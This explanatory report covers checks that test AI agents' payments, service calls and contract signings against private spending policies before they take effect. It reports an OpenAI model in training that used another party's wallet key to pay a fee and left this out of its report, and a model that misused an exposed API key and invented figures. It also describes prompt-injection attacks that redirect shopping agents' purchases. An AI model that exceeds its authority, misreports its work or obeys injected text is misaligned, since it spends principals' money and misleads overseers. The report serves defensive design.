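# Checking AI agents' payments, service calls and contracts against private policies

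## Agents that pay, call services and sign, and the rules they act under

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to choose and carry out the steps of a task. Companies use agents to reorder supplies, book travel, buy data and settle invoices. In doing so, agents spend money, change records and accept terms on behalf of someone else, called the principal. The principal normally limits how much the agent may spend and with whom. A pre-action check compares the agent's proposed action with those limits before the action takes effect. The check becomes harder when the limits must stay secret from the agent, the other side of the deal or the public, because people then have to rely on a result without seeing the rules behind it.

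Agents already make many payments, though most are tiny. They have made more than 138 million since May 2025 over the x402 protocol on the Base blockchain, according to Chainalysis figures reported in BTC-ECHO's German article *USDC im Aufwind*. Over 87% were for ten cents or less. Roberts (2026), in *AI agents are shopping like never before*, describes a larger budget in a Mastercard video, where the maker of a granola bar gives her agent $400 to build and run an advertising campaign, including images and music. Mastercard's chief executive calls these "early days" and says volumes are not yet significant overall, according to The Paypers' *Mastercard and OpenAI sign agentic commerce partnership*.

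### From a model's output to an action

A language model on its own only produces text. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide for developers who build on the company's Claude models, explains how the text turns into action. The developer gives the model a list of tools and specifies the inputs that each one takes. To use a tool, the model emits a structured request, for instance "pay invoice" with a supplier, an amount and an invoice number. Other software reads this request, carries out the operation and hands the result back to the model, which then picks the next step. The loop runs until the model gives a final answer or stops for some other reason. Since the model never executes anything itself, there is a moment between the request and the act, and a check can use that moment. (For a few tools, such as web search, Anthropic's own servers run the operation, and the developer usually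 sees it only once it is complete.)

When an agent pays by card, the merchant sends a request to the card's issuer, which approves or declines it. This step is called authorisation. The money moves at settlement, usually one or two days later according to *Issuing for agents*, a guide to giving agents cards from the payment company Stripe. The settled amount can differ from the authorised amount if, for example, a restaurant adds a tip or a supplier makes a mistake. In Stripe's example, a firm authorises $75 and the merchant settles $92. In a bank transfer, the payer's bank debits one account and instructs the payee's bank to credit another. On a blockchain, a ledger that many computers maintain jointly, the payer signs a message and the network updates the balances. Agents there mostly pay in stablecoins such as USDC, tokens whose issuer promises to keep them worth one dollar.

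A service call, or API call, is a request from one program to another over a fixed interface. It usually carries a secret key that identifies the customer. Looking up the price of a pump changes nothing at the supplier, although the supplier may charge for the call. Anthropic's guide classes calls that make changes, such as ordering 500 pumps or deleting a customer's record, as actions with side effects.

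An electronic signature is any electronic mark someone uses to show agreement to a document, such as a typed name or a click on "I accept". An agent can produce one by calling a signing service or filling in a supplier's web form. Technically this is another service call, but whether the mark binds the firm depends on the law and the agent's authority.

A digital signature is a short value that the signer computes from a message and a private key. The signer publishes a matching public key, which anyone can use to check the signature against the message. If a firm signs "pay the supplier $42,000" and somebody changes the amount to $43,000, the check fails. CryptoPotato's *Visa Launches AI Agent Wallet That Lets US Users Earn OUSD* reports that Visa identifies agents this way under its Trusted Agent Protocol, in which an agent signs its requests and a merchant checks them against a published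 key. A valid signature shows that someone used the private key on exactly this message, but not that the person or program using the key had permission to.

### How agents pay today

The simplest arrangement is to give the agent a card. *Agent cards*, a help page from Mercury, a financial company that serves businesses, describes a virtual card whose number, expiry date and security code the agent can fetch itself. The issuer applies the limits. With Stripe, a firm can cap each payment and the monthly total, restrict the card of an agent that books travel to airlines and hotels, or issue a card that expires after one use. The firm can also have Stripe send its server the merchant's name, the amount and any notes attached to the card for each purchase, which the server then approves or declines. If the server does not respond within two seconds (the default), Stripe applies the card's standing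 rules.

Some services, such as the consumer wallet Link, instead have the user review each spending request before the agent receives a one-time card or token, as Stripe's *Giving agents the ability to pay* explains. By contrast, Mastercard (2026) launched Agent Pay for Machines in June for purchases that agents make from each other in rapid succession. The firm sets permissions and spending limits beforehand, the agent pays with vouchers, and the service providers total the vouchers and submit them for settlement, according to Mastercard's *Agent Pay for Machines*.

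Ordinary card fees suit very small payments badly. *The Web4 Agent Economy* (2026), a study of agents that trade on blockchains, gives the arithmetic: a flat fee of $0.30, which Visa's US schedule lists for certain supermarket debit purchases, nearly cancels a payment of $0.31. The protocol x402 serves this end of the market. It revives status code 402, "Payment Required", which the web's HTTP standard has contained since the 1990s and which few ever adopted, as Base's *x402 payments* recounts. An x402 payment goes like this:

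1. The agent requests something from a server, for example a feed of market prices.
2. The server replies with code 402 and its terms, which include the amount, the currency, the recipient's address and a time limit.
3. The agent's wallet signs an authorisation for those terms, and the agent repeats the request with the authorisation attached.
4. A service known as a facilitator checks the signature, the payer's balance, the amount and the time window, and submits the payment to the blockchain.

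The sample messages in *x402 Specification v2* set a price of 10,000 base units of USDC, or one cent, and give the client 60 seconds to pay. Each authorisation also contains a nonce, a number that works only once, so nobody can replay the authorisation (use it a second time). The specification leaves the payer's budget management out of scope, so other software has to determine whether the principal would have wanted the payment. Coinbase, the cryptocurrency company that started the protocol, has since handed it to a foundation with 40 members, including Visa, Mastercard and Google. The Linux Foundation (2026), which hosts that foundation, describes support for cards as well as stablecoins.

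Blockchain wallets can enforce their own rules. Anyone with its key controls an ordinary account, but a wallet can also be a smart contract, a program stored on the blockchain that runs as written whenever someone calls it. *SoK* (Zhang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agent payments on blockchains, describes wallets under the Ethereum standard ERC-4337, which run their own validation code before executing each operation. That code can check signatures and enforce rate limits and running totals. *AgentBank* (Xiang, Perešíni and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to a shared bank, where a contract limits what each agent can spend from pooled funds.

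Payment rails differ in who enforces the limits on a payment and in what outsiders can see. On card rails, the issuer of a restricted card token checks merchant, amount and expiry before money moves (You, Joshi and colleagues, 2026, *Signed but Unbound*). On a public blockchain, the smart contract of the token being spent does the checking, and it checks only the fields that the wallet signed. In *ERC-8366*, junbeomlee proposes an Ethereum standard for private spending rules, arguing that existing wallet-permission standards enforce spending limits but leave the policy public.

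### A payment of $42,000

A manufacturer might use an AI agent to buy parts. The agent may pay at most $50,000 at a time and $200,000 a month, and only to approved suppliers. It may not sign a contract longer than 12 months without a person's approval. Firms that follow current advice will have similar rules. The consultancy Thoughtworks recommends cumulative spending limits, a defined class of counterparties, and extra verification for new suppliers and long-term contracts. In this example, the agent proposes to pay a supplier $42,000.

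The amount is under the cap. The supplier must also be on the approved list, and the firm must have paid out no more than $158,000 so far this month, or the new payment will break the monthly limit. The rule on contracts does not apply, since the agent is not signing anything.

The manufacturer is the principal, the supplier is the counterparty, and the manufacturer's rules are the policy, or ruleset. A policy engine is software that applies the policy. It takes the proposed payment, the supplier list and the month's running total, and returns a verdict of allow or deny. If the accounting system is down and the running total is unavailable, the verdict is that the engine could not decide. A verdict does not block a payment, so the firm also needs an enforcement point, which is a component that can hold the payment back, such as a bank, a gateway, a signing service or a smart contract. In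 Stripe's purchase-by-purchase arrangement, the firm's server reaches the verdict and Stripe blocks the charge. An internal or external auditor checks afterwards whether the policy allowed the payments that went through, and may need to see rules that the supplier must not see.

The supplier is about to ship $42,000 worth of pumps and wants assurance that the payment is authorised. A payment on its way does not quite give it that, because a firm that pays with a Stripe-issued card has 110 days after the transaction clears to dispute the charge as not validly authorised. It is also unsettled who bears the loss when an authorised agent makes the wrong payment. PYMNTS's *Card Networks Use B2B Payments to Write the Rules for Agentic Commerce* calls liability the next battleground in payments.

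Showing the supplier the policy would remove most of the doubt, but the manufacturer does not want the supplier to learn the cap and use it in the next price negotiation. If the manufacturer only declares that the payment is in order, the supplier has to rely on its word, passed on by an agent. A mandate, which is a signed statement of what the principal has authorised the agent to do, is stronger evidence, but a mandate that states the cap also discloses it. The supplier therefore needs evidence that a rule it cannot read permits this payment.

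### Commitments, proofs and enclaves

Cryptography makes it possible to commit to a number without revealing it. A hash function H turns any data into a short value of fixed length, and in practice nobody can find two inputs that give the same value. To commit to its cap, the manufacturer picks a long random number r, computes C = H(50,000, r) and gives C to the supplier. The supplier cannot work out the cap from C. Without r, it could hash every round figure until one matched. If the manufacturer later reveals 50,000 and r, the supplier can recompute C and check that the cap has not changed. Payment systems use the same method to tie a payment to an order. You et al. tested copies of deployed contract code with x402's usual random nonce, and an attacker could pass off a payment as settling a different order of equal price in all 300 trials. When the nonce was a hash of the agreed terms,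 the attack failed every time.

A commitment alone doesn't show that $42,000 is within the cap, but a zero-knowledge proof can. Such a proof convinces a verifier that a statement is true and reveals nothing beyond its truth. Here the statement is "I know a cap and a random number r that hash to C, and the cap is at least $42,000." The supplier sees C and the amount, which are the public inputs. The cap and r stay hidden and form the witness. The supplier learns only that the cap is at least $42,000. Whoever makes the proof must know the witness, so if the cap is to stay secret from the agent, the policy engine has to make the proof. Soundness protects the supplier, because someone without a valid witness has only a negligible chance of producing a proof that passes.

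Soundness covers only the statement as programmed. Engineers write the statement as a circuit, a set of equations that the public inputs and the witness must satisfy together. If the programmer mistakenly compares the payment with the monthly limit, a payment of $90,000 will come with a valid proof. junbeomlee therefore treats a bug in the circuit as a bug in the spending control. The public inputs must also be correct, because a proof about a different, higher cap is useless to the supplier. Under ERC-8366, the wallet contract assembles these inputs itself for this reason. It takes the recipient and the amount from the payment and the commitment from the owner's earlier registration, then adds its own address and the identifier of the blockchain.

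The manufacturer could also load its policy engine and its cap into an enclave, a walled-off area in a computer chip where a program runs shielded from the machine's operator. The chip can issue an attestation, a signed statement that identifies the program running there by its hash. The supplier would compare that hash with the hash of a program that it, or a reviewer it trusts, has examined. If they matched, it would accept a signed "allow" for the $42,000 without seeing the cap. The supplier would then depend on the chip's maker and on nobody having broken the enclave's protection. The attestation covers only the program, so if the manufacturer's accounting system fed the enclave the wrong running total, the verdict would be wrong even though the attestation was valid.

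## Why transfers, service calls and signatures need checking beforehand

A wrong answer in a chat does no harm until somebody acts on it, and the reader can check it first. But if an agent sends $42,000 to the wrong supplier, the money is gone before anyone has checked the payment. How much the manufacturer gets back depends on how it paid. A cardholder can dispute a charge, but a blockchain transfer can generally be recovered only if the recipient returns it. Disclosed data, such as the manufacturer's price ceiling, can't be taken back once a supplier has seen it. A signature may commit the manufacturer for months to terms that nobody there has read.

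Agents also work fast enough to repeat an error many times before anyone notices, and a series of actions can do damage even when each one is within the rules. If the manufacturer's agent pays $42,000 five times in a month, each payment is under the $50,000 cap, but the $210,000 total breaks the monthly limit. The agent could also get around the cap by splitting a $90,000 invoice into two smaller payments. *Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandh and colleagues, 2026) describes 48 threats to Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), a standard for signed purchases by agents. In one, several cooperating agents each take a permitted step, but together they produce an authorisation that exceeds what the user wanted.

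### Mistakes, manipulation and exceeded authority

The simplest payment mistakes are paying the wrong amount and paying the same invoice twice. Somebody may also tamper with what the agent reads, for example by changing the bank details on an invoice. A payment that exceeds the agent's authority is harder to spot because it can look sensible. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Put Corporate Card Spending Rules to the Test* (2026) gives the example of a company that approves a renewal with a named supplier. If the agent accepts a cheaper quote from another seller, the payment is within the card's limit but outside the approval.

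A service call can go wrong because of a bad input, such as an order for 500 pumps when the factory needs 50. Manipulation can also cause a harmless call to leak information. Aviv et al. describe a competitor that offers a price-quoting tool under nearly the same name as the genuine one. Some of the agent's requests then go to the competitor, which collects the amounts and cart identifiers in them. It returns correct quotes, so nothing looks wrong. An agent can also act without authority. The Free Press Journal's *An OpenAI Agent Stole Funds From A Crypto Wallet* mentions a model that used an exposed API key without permission and then made up the figures it could not retrieve.

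When an agent accepts terms, the mistake often concerns something nobody thought to specify. A legal alert on Mondaq, a site that carries law firms' articles, describes a hypothetical flight booking that meets every instruction but leaves the passenger only an hour to clear customs and recheck the bags. A manipulated screen can also show a user one set of terms while the user signs another. The manufacturer's agent would exceed its authority by accepting a 24-month contract at any price, because anything over 12 months needs a person's approval.

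### Three cases from 2025 and 2026

In February 2026 an agent called Lobstar Wilde gave a stranger tokens worth about $450,000 instead of about $300. *My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend*, by the agent's developer, pashpashpash, attributes the mistake to lost memory and rules out an attack. The developer had given the agent a wallet with $50,000 and told it to do whatever it wanted. Someone else had created a token in the agent's name and put 5% of the supply, about 52 million tokens, in its wallet. When the agent's session crashed, the developer started a new one and had the agent read its old conversations. The agent relearned from these its habit of buying a few hundred dollars' worth of tokens for people who begged online, but not that it already held 52 million. It made another such purchase, checked its balance only afterwards, mistook the whole balance for the purchase and sent it.

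Finance Magnates' *AI Crypto Bot “Accidentally” Drops 52 Million Memecoin, Flooding an X Wallet* reports that the agent mistakenly sent a thousand times the intended number of tokens, worth about $250,000. The recipient could reportedly sell only about $40,000 worth because few people were buying. Nothing indicates that anyone reversed the transfer, but the publicity brought in trading fees, and the developer says the wallet soon held over $300,000. The agent had no rule prohibiting the transfer. A cap of $1,000 per gift would have blocked it, regardless of what the agent believed its balance was.

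In March 2025 a trading agent called aixbt lost 55.5 ether, about $100,000. The agent's account posted that someone had "baited" it into sending the money. A person affiliated with the project said instead that an intruder had got into a control dashboard and queued two malicious replies, according to Protos' *'AI' crypto trading agent, aixbt, hacked for $100K*. The agent's version is weak evidence, because it gave the loss as 30 ether. If the affiliated person's version is right, a model that was harder to fool would not have prevented the loss, but a spending limit that the dashboard could not override might have.

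In the most recent case, an agent paid a fee from a wallet it had no permission to use. On 26 June 2026, OpenAI was training a model on a task that involved publishing programs on Sepolia, a practice network for Ethereum whose tokens have no market value. Publishing requires a fee, but OpenAI had not supplied a funded wallet. The model first tried to get free test tokens. When that failed, it wrote a script that checked 362 addresses whose keys anyone could derive from publicly known phrases, found one with enough funds and signed the transaction with that wallet's key. The network accepted the payment because the signature was valid. Engadget's *An OpenAI research agent 'stole' test Ethereum to finish a coding task* reports that the model's reasoning described the tokens as "valueless" and "abandoned". The model's final report did not mention where the fee had come from, and OpenAI discovered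 the episode only on 25 September.

### Valid signatures on the wrong purchase

AP2 attaches signatures to the user's request, the cart and the payment so that later changes can be detected. But before anyone signs, the agent decides what to buy by reading product listings written by merchants, and a model may follow an instruction hidden in a listing, an attack known as prompt injection.

Debi, Zhu and Sen Gupta (2026), in *Whispers of Wealth*, built an AP2 shopping agent on Google's Gemini-2.5-Flash model and asked it for outdoor basketball shoes. The agent never put an irrelevant product first in ten trials with ordinary listings, but when one product's description contained a hidden instruction, it put that product first in all ten. In a separate attack, a malicious user obtained other customers' data in two of ten trials. The signatures remained valid throughout. Ten trials of one request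 on one model are too few to estimate a rate, but they show that the attack works.

Louck, Dvir and Stulman (2026), in *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision*, ran a larger test on the sample agents that Google publishes with AP2. In 90% of trials, text in a listing caused the agent to fetch another user's payment details. In 56%, an instruction led to a validly signed cart with an item the listing had not shown, a changed price or a wrong total. In another attack, the merchant made a claim about stock or about which product had replaced which, without giving any instruction, and the agent recommended the more expensive product in 73.3% of trials.

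These rates are probably higher than an ordinary merchant's text would achieve, because the researchers refined their wording against undefended agents and report the last round. The rates also vary by model. The claim about stock worked in 23.3% of trials with one Google model and 73.3% with its successor, but in only 1.2% with another vendor's model. A buyer can't tell from a model's price or brand how susceptible it is.

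Louck et al. could block the first two attacks without rejecting any legitimate purchase. Their software ties each payment lookup to the logged-in user and compares the cart with the listing that the agent saw. It cannot block the attack that relies on a claim about stock, because the cart and the listing agree, so it asks the user to confirm when the agent picks the more expensive of two suitable products, unless the user has set a budget. A budget only limits the loss. With a $50,000 budget, the manufacturer's agent could still pay $42,000 for pumps that were available for $30,000.

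Google acknowledges in its security document for AP2 that "preventing prompt injection attacks is infeasible". The protocol relies instead on constraints in the mandate, such as a maximum amount or a list of permitted payees. Louck et al. found that the sample agent for purchases with the user present leaves these constraints empty, and an empty list never produces a violation.

A merchant can also influence the constraints that an agent writes into a payment mandate. In a demonstration by Aviv and colleagues, a user asks for one camera at no more than $50. The merchant's terms claim that the purchase may require up to $80, and the agent sets the mandate's maximum at $80 and leaves out any restriction on the payee. A second agent should object, but an update has loosened its instructions, and it accepts the merchant's explanation. The user sees no warning and approves the mandate, which allows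 the merchant to charge $80. The researchers' remedy is a fixed rule outside the model that rejects any maximum above the user's stated limit, whatever reasons the merchant gives.

### Who bears the loss in the United States

After a bad payment, the customer's claim against the bank depends largely on whether the payment counts as authorised, which is a separate question from whether the agent followed its instructions.

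Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act and Regulation E, which implements it, an electronic transfer from a consumer's account, including a debit card payment, is unauthorised if another person starts it without actual authority and the consumer receives no benefit. But the regulation, as reproduced in BankersOnline's *Part 1005*, makes an exception for anyone to whom the consumer has given the "access device". Transfers by that person do not count as unauthorised until the consumer tells the bank that the permission has ended. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official interpretation, *Comment for 1005.2 Definitions*, lists debit cards, PINs and other means of starting a transfer as access devices.

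Suppose a consumer gives an agent her debit card and tells it to spend at most $100 on shoes, and it spends $400. Because she supplied the card, the bank can treat the payment as authorised. The Mondaq alert reads the rule this way for both human and AI helpers. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2021) points out that a transfer can still be unauthorised if a fraudster tricked the consumer into handing over access. It is less clear that this exception helps someone who willingly gave access to an honest agent that a merchant then misled.

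Regulation Z limits a credit card holder's liability for unauthorised use to $50, as America's Credit Unions' *Back to Basics* explains. Under Regulation E the loss can be much larger, and at the top tier it has no limit. However, the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 1026.12 Special credit card provisions* (2014) counts a use as unauthorised only if the person using the card had no "actual, implied, or apparent authority". Apparent authority is the authority that outsiders can reasonably infer from the principal's conduct. Someone who gives an agent a card makes the agent look entitled to use it, so the agent's overspending arguably doesn't count as unauthorised.

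Credit card holders can also dispute charges for goods that they did not accept or that the seller did not deliver as agreed. In practice the merchant then bears the loss. A merchant can contest a claim of unauthorised use with evidence that the cardholder authorised the payment, but an earlier article on Mondaq raises the question of how the merchant could prove this when an agent placed the order. The supplier of the pumps would face the same problem if the manufacturer paid by card and later disputed the charge.

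A bank transfer from the manufacturer would fall under Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, which governs commercial payment orders and all wire transfers and which every state has adopted in substantially the same form. The bank and its customer may agree in advance on a commercially reasonable security procedure. If the bank then follows it in good faith, the order generally binds the customer, even if nobody authorised it, according to the more recent Mondaq alert. If the agent uses the firm's correct credentials to order a $60,000 transfer, and the procedure doesn't include the firm's internal $50,000 cap, the bank pays and the firm normally bears the loss. The firm would probably be better off if it had included the cap in the procedure, but it would then have had to disclose the cap to the bank.

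The firm could still bring a claim against the company that provides the agent. The payment statutes do not resolve such a claim. According to the alert, courts will probably look at what the user said, what the agent understood and what records exist. A record of which rule the agent's payment passed or failed would be useful evidence.

### How banks, card networks and retailers responded in 2026

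The alert calls the position between customer and bank largely settled, but several banks acted as though it were not. Meta launched its assistant Muse in September 2026, and banks worried that customers would give it their passwords. Rick Wurster, chief executive of the broker Charles Schwab, asked who would be liable if something went wrong, according to Digital Trends' *US banks want to block AI agents from moving your money*. The Paypers' *Citi and BofA restrict AI agent access to accounts* reports that Bank of America is limiting agents' access until it works out who is liable, and wants a person to approve money leaving an account. The National Law Review's *Major Banks Move to Block or Limit Customer-Directed AI Agents* describes the measures four other institutions took in October.

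| Institution | Policy on outside agents | What customers can still do |
|---|---|---|
| JPMorgan Chase | Does not let them act in accounts. From 1 January 2027, its terms treat everything an agent does with a customer's access as authorised | Share balances and other data through open banking providers |
| Charles Schwab | Blocks attempts to move money, 10 to 20 times a week | Use the firm's own assistant; Schwab is developing read-only connections |
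| Citigroup | Does not let them log in or make transactions | Share limited data through certain providers |
| Wells Fargo | Allows them at the customer's own risk. Terms effective 24 November 2026 treat all their transactions as authorised | Use an agent, although the bank can end its access at any time |

An agent that logs in with a customer's password looks exactly like the customer to the bank. The National Law Review notes that it has all the customer's permissions, no limits of its own and no separate record of what it did. The bank therefore cannot apply a $100 limit to the agent and a higher one to its owner. Banks also have a commercial motive for blocking agents, which could move idle deposits into accounts that pay 3.3% to 5%. Paying even 3% on such balances would cost JPMorgan, Bank of America and Wells Fargo $47 billion a year. Gulf News' *Major US banks block AI agents from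 accessing customer accounts* found no confirmed reports of customers losing money in the episodes that prompted the October coverage.

Card networks took a more permissive approach. Visa requires companies that offer agent payments to register with it, verify the user's instruction, enforce controls that match what the user delegated, and keep records. In effect, this requires a check before the agent pays. A provider that complies will probably avoid fines from the network, but according to Mondaq, its customers can still sue it for exceeding their instructions.

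Retailers are split on whether to let AI agents shop on their sites. Amazon blocked Muse in September, after suing the AI company Perplexity in November 2025 over purchases by its browser agent. On 21 October, Walmart instead announced "Agent Profiles", which let customers register each agent separately. According to The Straits Times' *Walmart launches tools for AI agents to shop for customers*, a customer can approve every purchase or set a limit such as $50, $100 or $200, and can delete the profile at any time. CNA's *Walmart launches tools for AI agents to shop for customers* reports that agents get no access to payment card data. If an agent orders the wrong thing, the normal returns policy applies, according to iProUP's *Walmart lanza agentes de IA que podrán hacer las compras*.

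This gives shoppers a working limit that the agent cannot get past by argument. But the customer sets the limit in a Walmart account, so the seller knows how much the agent may spend. That may not matter much for groceries at fixed prices, but it would not suit the manufacturer's dealings with its pump supplier.

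## Where the check sits between a proposed action and its execution

Walmart's limits work because an agent cannot place an order without going through Walmart's servers. The manufacturer likewise needs a point that all its own payments must pass through and that the agent does not control.

### From proposal to record

The pump payment begins as a structured request from the agent's model to pay the supplier $42,000. *Before the Tool Call* (Uchibeke, 2026) describes one way to intercept it, a specification called the Open Agent Passport. Before every tool call, the software that runs the agent calls a piece of code known as a hook, and the tool does not start until the hook returns "allow". Text that leads the model to request a payment has no effect on the hook.

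The enforcement point next puts the request into a fixed form. "Pay the pump supplier" is too vague to check, because the supplier may have two bank accounts and the agent could choose between them later. *From Intent to Execution Grant* (Wu, Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) requires every detail that could affect the outcome to have a single value before the check starts. For the pump payment, these details are the payee's account number, the amount, the currency, the invoice number and the time by which the payment must go out. The enforcement point writes them in the same order and format each time, so the same payment always produces the same hash. If anyone changes the account number afterwards, the hash changes and the payment counts as a new action that needs its own check.

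The policy engine then evaluates the action. Uchibeke's algorithm first tests whether the agent's credential is active and covers payments, and whether a policy for payments exists. It then goes through the rules and denies the action at the first one it breaks. If the action breaks none, the algorithm returns "allow" unless the credential requires a person's approval. The pump payment passes if the supplier is approved and the payment keeps the month's total within the limit. A 24-month contract would go to a manager.

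This last route, called escalation, takes time. Fernandez (2026) points out in *Atomic Decision Boundaries* that the figures may have changed by the time the person answers. If the engine checks a payment on Tuesday and a manager approves it on Thursday, the engine has to check it again on Thursday. Uchibeke's software does not implement escalation yet. Another policy engine for agents, presented in *Sapien* (2026), avoids burdening the user by returning each denial to the agent, which can correct its request. If the policy is private, however, the agent learns something about the policy's limits from these denials.

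In the design by Wu and colleagues, an "allow" does not itself move money. It can lead to a grant, a single-use permission tied to the hash of one payment, which can expire or be revoked before it is used. In 100 trials, the researchers had 32 processes try to use the same grant at the same moment, and exactly one succeeded each time. They work for a security vendor, and their test of a small reference program is weak evidence of how a live payment system would behave. They also leave the firm to ensure that nobody can pay without a grant.

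Finally, the enforcement point keeps records. Erik P, in *Response to Consultation*, an individual's submission to the Financial Stability Board, says each record should include the time, the agent, hashes of the payment details and of the inputs that influenced them, and the rules applied. Each record also contains the hash of the previous one, so deleting one leaves a visible gap. The enforcement point records denied requests too, because a run of denials may be the first sign that someone has hijacked the agent.

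The check adds little delay. Uchibeke measured a median of 53 milliseconds per check on the server, excluding network time.

### Denial by default, without a language model

When the engine cannot reach a verdict, the enforcement point should block the payment, because a late payment does the manufacturer less harm than a wrong one. Wu and colleagues likewise treat a policy's evidence requirement as unmet if the evidence is missing, out of date or contradictory. Without a verdict, Erik P would block financial and irreversible actions but let minor, reversible ones run for a while on an earlier approval.

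Card systems do not always deny by default. If a firm has not set up a server to review purchases, Stripe approves those that reach this stage without consulting the firm, according to its *Issuing authorizations*. If the firm has a server but it does not answer in time, Stripe's *Issuing real-time authorizations* says that a timeout setting determines the outcome. The setting can be "approve" or "decline", so a firm that wants denial by default has to choose "decline".

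A language model should have no part in the verdict, because anyone who can put text in front of it can try to persuade it to approve an action. It may also answer the same question differently at different times, which makes its verdicts hard to audit. Uchibeke's company ran a public contest in which people tried to talk an AI banking agent into unauthorised transfers. Under a permissive policy, 74.6% of 788 attempts succeeded. The model refused to request a transfer in only about a quarter of attempts, which shows that it was a poor barrier. Under a restrictive policy, none of 879 attempts succeeded, but that policy gave the agent no capabilities and a limit of $0, so it would have blocked an honest payment as well.

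### Five places for the check

*Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), a survey of the field, notes that where a check runs determines which operations it can inspect and which effects it can block. The manufacturer has five main options.

| Place of the check | If the agent is compromised | Routes to the money that stay open |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's prompt | The agent can ignore the limits | All of them |
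| A tool gateway | The agent can request anything, but only permitted calls go through | Any program or password the agent can use outside the gateway |
| The card issuer | The agent can spend up to the card's limits | Bank transfers, wallets and other cards |
| A signing service that holds the key | The agent can propose payments but not sign them | Payments that do not need this key |
| A smart-contract wallet | The agent can spend only as the contract's rules permit | Money held outside the contract |

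A limit written into the prompt is still useful because an agent that hasn't been manipulated will waste less time on payments the firm would block. But it provides no security, since anyone who manipulates the model also manipulates the check.

A gateway is the easiest place to apply the firm's full rules, because it can look up the invoice, the supplier list and the month's total. But it only controls calls that pass through it. Uchibeke's guarantee assumes that the software running the agent always calls the hook, and he cites a warning from Nvidia that an application can no longer monitor what happens once it passes control to another program. An agent that can run its own scripts and finds the bank password in a file can make payments without going through the gateway, so the gateway should hold the password.

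The card issuer is outside the firm's systems, so a compromised agent cannot get around it when using that card, but the issuer has less information about the purchase. Stripe's *Issuing spending controls* lists limits by amount, country and type of business. Controls for individual merchants are still in a private preview, so the manufacturer could enforce its supplier list only by having its own server review each purchase. The pump payment would also fail until Stripe's support team lifted the $10,000 cap on each authorisation. The firm can loosen a card's limits through Stripe's API at any time, so the agent must not have the firm's API key.

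A signing service can check every payment that needs its key, whatever software the agent uses to request the payment, but it cannot stop the agent from using other keys. The OpenAI model that paid a fee from a stranger's test wallet worked out that wallet's key by itself, so a signing service for OpenAI's own wallets would not have prevented the payment.

*Secure Autonomous Agent Payments* (Acharya, 2025) proposes a smart-contract wallet that holds the agent's funds. Before each payment, the wallet verifies the user's signed mandate or checks the amount against what the agent has already spent that day, then pays or aborts. Suppliers could read the manufacturer's limits in an ordinary contract on a public blockchain, so Acharya adds zero-knowledge proofs to hide the limits. The paper analyzes possible attacks but reports no experiment.

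The manufacturer would do best to combine a gateway that applies the private rules with a signing service that refuses any payment without the gateway's grant. The agent would then gain nothing by avoiding the gateway.

### When prices and balances move after the check

A payment can pass the check and still break the rules when it goes out. In Fernandez's example, an agent wants to transfer money from a shared account. The policy engine finds enough money and allows the transfer, but another agent repays a loan from the same account before the transfer runs, and the balance falls too low. A better-written rule would not help, because the decision was correct when the engine made it. Fernandez proves that a system which checks first and acts later cannot rule out such cases if others can change the relevant figures in between. A firm can avoid the problem by locking the figures or by checking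 and acting in one indivisible step.

Researchers have only recently begun to study this gap in AI agents. The review *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) found two papers on it. One of them, *Mind the Gap* (Lilienthal and Hong, 2025), built a test of 66 tasks and tried three defences, one of which merges the tool that checks with the tool that acts. Together, the defences reduced the share of runs with such a gap only from 12% to 8%.

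*Proof-Gated Signing* (Ghosh, 2026) closes the gap for blockchain wallets by having the wallet also check the result of a transaction. A program called the guard holds the signing key, so the agent can only propose transactions. The guard runs each proposal on a copy of the blockchain and records how the wallet's balances change. It refuses to sign if money would go to an account not on the payee list, an untrusted contract would keep permission to withdraw tokens, or a contract the wallet owns would get a new owner.

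The guard also limits losses. The loss L is the value that leaves the wallet minus the value that comes in and minus payments to approved payees. V is the value that leaves, again without those payments. In the experiments, the policy was

L ≤ $25 + 3% of V,

and total losses in a session had to stay within $5,000. If the manufacturer paid for the pumps in USDC, L would be zero, because the supplier would receive everything that left the wallet. A trade of one token for another usually has some loss, and its size depends on the prices that the guard uses.

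Those prices may be slightly wrong, so the policy has to hold for every price within 0.5% of the quoted one. Because the guard cannot try them all, it gives the negated policy to an SMT solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a set of mathematical conditions. The solver looks for a price in this band at which the transaction breaks the policy. If it finds one, the guard refuses the transaction and gives that price as the reason. If the solver proves that there is none, the policy holds across the whole band.

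Suppose the wallet sells 20,000 USDC for ether quoted at $2,500, and the trial run returns 7.95 ether. At the quoted prices, the loss is $125. In the worst case within the band, USDC is worth $1.005 and ether $2,487.50. The loss is then about $324, which is below the $628 the rule allows, so the trade passes.

The guard turns this result into conditions that the wallet can enforce. At most 20,000 USDC may leave, and at least 7.8705 ether must arrive, which is 1% less than in the trial run. The guard uses the solver to check whether any outcome that meets these conditions could break the policy. The worst such outcome loses about $522, which the policy allows. If the 1% tolerance had allowed an outcome that breaks the policy, the guard would have required the full 7.95 ether, and rejected the trade if that also failed the check. The guard then signs the trade together with its conditions.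 The wallet contract records its balances, makes the trade, compares the balances again and cancels everything if a condition fails. All of this happens within one blockchain transaction, so nobody can change anything in between. If an attacker moved the price so that only 7.6 ether arrived, the wallet would cancel the trade.

Ghosh tested the system on 140 harmful and 120 harmless scenarios. In 50 of the harmful ones, the attacker changed something after the check, for example by replacing a trading contract's code or raising a token's transfer fee.

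| Defence | Harmful scenarios prevented | Harmless scenarios passed | Attacks after the check that succeeded | Attackers' total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 100% | 50 of 50 | $12.18 million |
| List of approved contracts and recipients | 71.4% | 83.3% | 40 of 50 | $558,000 |
| Trial run and solver only | 57.9% | 97.5% | 50 of 50 | $855,000 |
| Proof-Gated Signing without receipt checks | 86.4% | 97.5% | 10 of 50 | $80,000 |
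| Proof-Gated Signing | 93.6% | 97.5% | 0 of 50 | $42,000 |

The receipt checks matter when a token charges a fee on transfers. In ten scenarios, the attacker raised the fee after the check, and the payee would have received only 10% to 70% of the payment. The wallet sent the expected amount, so checking its own balance would not have revealed the shortfall. An independent audit found a related flaw in Ghosh's first version, which counted the amount the agent meant to pay even if the payee received less.

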